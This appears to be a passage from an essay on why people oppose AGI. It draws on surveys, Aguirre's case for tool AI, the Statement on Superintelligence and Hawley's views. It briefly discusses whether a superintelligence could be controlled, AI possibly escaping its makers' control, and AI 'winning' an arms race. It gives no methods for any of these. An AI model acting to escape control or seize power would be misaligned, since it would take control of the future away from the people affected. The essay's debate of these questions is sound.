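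### What support for a ban shows

Surveys that do mention superhuman AI find wide support for stopping it. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey questioned 3,500 American adults in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. In 2023, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent a ban on sentient AI. Yet 71 per cent thought sentient AI would deserve respect. Some may have supported the ban on sentient AI to protect humans, and others to prevent artificial suffering, which is Metzinger's reason.

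It is easy to agree with a ban when agreeing has no consequences. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, reported in 2017 that 47 per cent of Americans supported a ban on slaughterhouses, though most of them presumably kept eating meat. Many people in 2023 had also given little thought to smarter-than-human AI. The size of the majority is evidence that people are uneasy, but not that they would vote for a ban after hearing what they might give up.

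In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who would not. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so the wording deserves scrutiny, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

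Interviews can reveal reasons that don't show up in answers to a yes-or-no question. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, participants who discussed moral issues tended to emphasize either the benefits or the risks, not both. One said that alarming words like "catastrophic" made them "switch off completely". Someone who reacts this way might leave extinction out of their reasons without having judged it unlikely.

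A better survey about AGI would add assumptions one at a time. Researchers could ask people whether they oppose AGI, then ask again supposing that everyone knew it would harm nobody. They could then add that a fair worldwide vote had approved it, and finally that people could always switch it off. People who dropped their opposition at the first assumption were worried about harm or risk. Those who dropped it at the second objected to having AGI imposed on them, and those who dropped it at the third objected to living under a power they could not remove. Those who still objected might be concerned about human nature, achievement or minds made to serve. Researchers would also have to ask whether people believed the assumptions, for the reason Royzman found.

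### Aguirre's case for tools

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, combines more of these reasons than most opponents do. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent anyone from building AGI, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the best human level. AI with only one or two of these properties could still be a powerful tool. A drug-design program may be brilliant but narrow, and an assistant may know about everything but act only when instructed. He would enforce the limit through caps on computing power and strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems.

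Most of Aguirre's reasons are about harm. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, lists dangers including mass unemployment, surveillance, new weapons and concentrated power. He argues at greater length about war. A race to build AGI can end by agreement, by one side's victory, by the destruction of everyone's capacity to continue, or with several sides building superintelligence. A government that saw a rival about to win would regard the rival's victory as a threat to its existence, so it would have a strong motive to attack first. Aguirre therefore thinks that unless the participants agree to stop, a race can end only in catastrophic conflict or with AI as the winner.

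Solving the control problem might make war more likely, because countries would have more reason to fight over an AGI they could control. This reason for opposing AGI would also disappear if countries could build it together and trust one another to share it.

Aguirre doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence. He compares a person trying to do so with a fern trying to run General Motors. The fern would achieve nothing even if a company rule required everyone to do what it wants. The comparison illustrates how hard it would be to supervise something much faster and more complex than oneself. It is less helpful on whether engineers could build in the right aims beforehand, because the fern had no part in designing General Motors. Aguirre still hopes that somebody might build a very different kind of general intelligence with provable safety properties.

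Aguirre also raises objections that don't depend on harm. He writes that a world full of powerful, independent AIs might be a good one for humans, but "it wouldn't be our world". This resembles Sparrow's objection to a kind master and Scheffler's attachment to humanity's future, although Aguirre doesn't say which he has in mind. He also calls it deeply wrong that nearly all of humanity has no part in the decision, and mentions in a footnote that people might create digital beings that suffer.

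He accepts that people may one day choose to build more independent systems, which he hopes would be like wise benefactors, once they know how to do it safely and humanity as a whole has decided to. So his complaint that the future would belong to AI is not an absolute constraint. He seems to object to people losing control of the future by default, so they could answer his objection by giving up that control deliberately. Sparrow would reply that AI would still be their master, even if they had chosen it.

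AI tools would address some of these concerns better than others. They would probably reduce the danger of extinction and leave decisions to humans, but a handful of companies could still own them, and a tool that discovers every new drug would leave chemists with little to achieve. A participant called Raymond in *Method, Mind, and Morality* thought that an AI built as a mere tool would let ill-intentioned people cause massive harm, because it could not refuse them.

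Aguirre can answer that a tool doesn't need to be a moral agent to refuse, since chatbots already decline to help people make poisons. But he also uses that refusal as a small example of losing control, because the software doesn't do what its user asks. His tools would have to follow society's rules over their users' wishes, and somebody would have to write those rules. This may be the right arrangement, but "human control" is an incomplete description of it unless he says which humans have control.

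### One demand, different grounds

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, asks for less than Aguirre does. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. It would not prohibit AGI as such, so a person could sign it and still want a machine that matches humans at intellectual work. The preamble lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, national security and extinction, without ranking them.

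The first condition would satisfy most people whose objection is instrumental. The second is closer to a demand for consent, and it allows for every other kind of objection. Voters could withhold their support because they feared for their jobs, believed that humans should not create a superior mind, or disliked the people building it. A signatory who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself can therefore accept the statement in the hope that the public will never agree, but she would have to oppose the statement if the public did agree.

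This helps explain the unusual range of people who signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Steve Wozniak also signed, although he has said he would like to be an AI's pet. The two positions are compatible, because a person can be happy to have an AI in charge and still want proof that it is safe.

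Some signatories gave their own reasons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the statement demanded adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers admit might cause extinction, and was not a ban in the usual sense. Prince Harry said that AI should serve humanity, not replace it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wanted tools that cure diseases, but not machines that imitate humans and manipulate children for profit. If researchers proved that a superintelligence was safe, Russell's reason would no longer apply, but Prince Harry's might still apply, depending on whether people could be safe and still be replaced.

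In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley attacked the transhumanist ambitions of technology leaders as incompatible with an American tradition that values the liberty and worth of ordinary working people. He also warned that AI would take their jobs and give a small elite more power. A generous income for displaced workers would address part of his objection, but not the complaint that they would lose their standing as people the country needs.

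However, Hawley's proposals deal mainly with harm. He and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that month to make developers submit advanced AI systems for government testing. Such tests could show whether a system might escape its makers' control, but not whether its makers had the wrong view of human life. Hawley may want the tests for their own sake, or because colleagues who don't share his view of transhumanism can still vote for them.

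| | What they want | Reasons about harm | Reasons that could outlast the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | No AGI until people know how to build it safely and humanity decides to | War, disruption, loss of control | The future would no longer be human |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public buy-in | Extinction, insecurity, job losses | Freedom, dignity and control |
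| Hawley | Government testing and protection for workers | Unemployment, an over-powerful elite | The worth of ordinary people, opposition to transhumanism |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A global ban on superintelligence with no end date | Extinction | None that the ban depends on |

Pope Leo's *Magnifica Humanitas* has more in common with Hawley's reasons than with his proposals. Like Hawley, Leo defends human dignity against technological ambition, but he does not reject AI.

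Opponents of AGI can act together without agreeing on their reasons, just as pacifists and generals can support the same arms treaty. A coalition that insisted on one theory of what is wrong with AGI would be very small. Their differences cause difficulty when someone offers a compromise, as a company might by agreeing to pass strict safety tests, give the public a share of its profits or hold a referendum. Russell would probably be most interested in the tests, and a worker who feared poverty in the profits. A person who objected to having AGI imposed on her might accept the referendum if it covered everyone affected. Someone who thinks humans should never create their superiors would reject all three offers.
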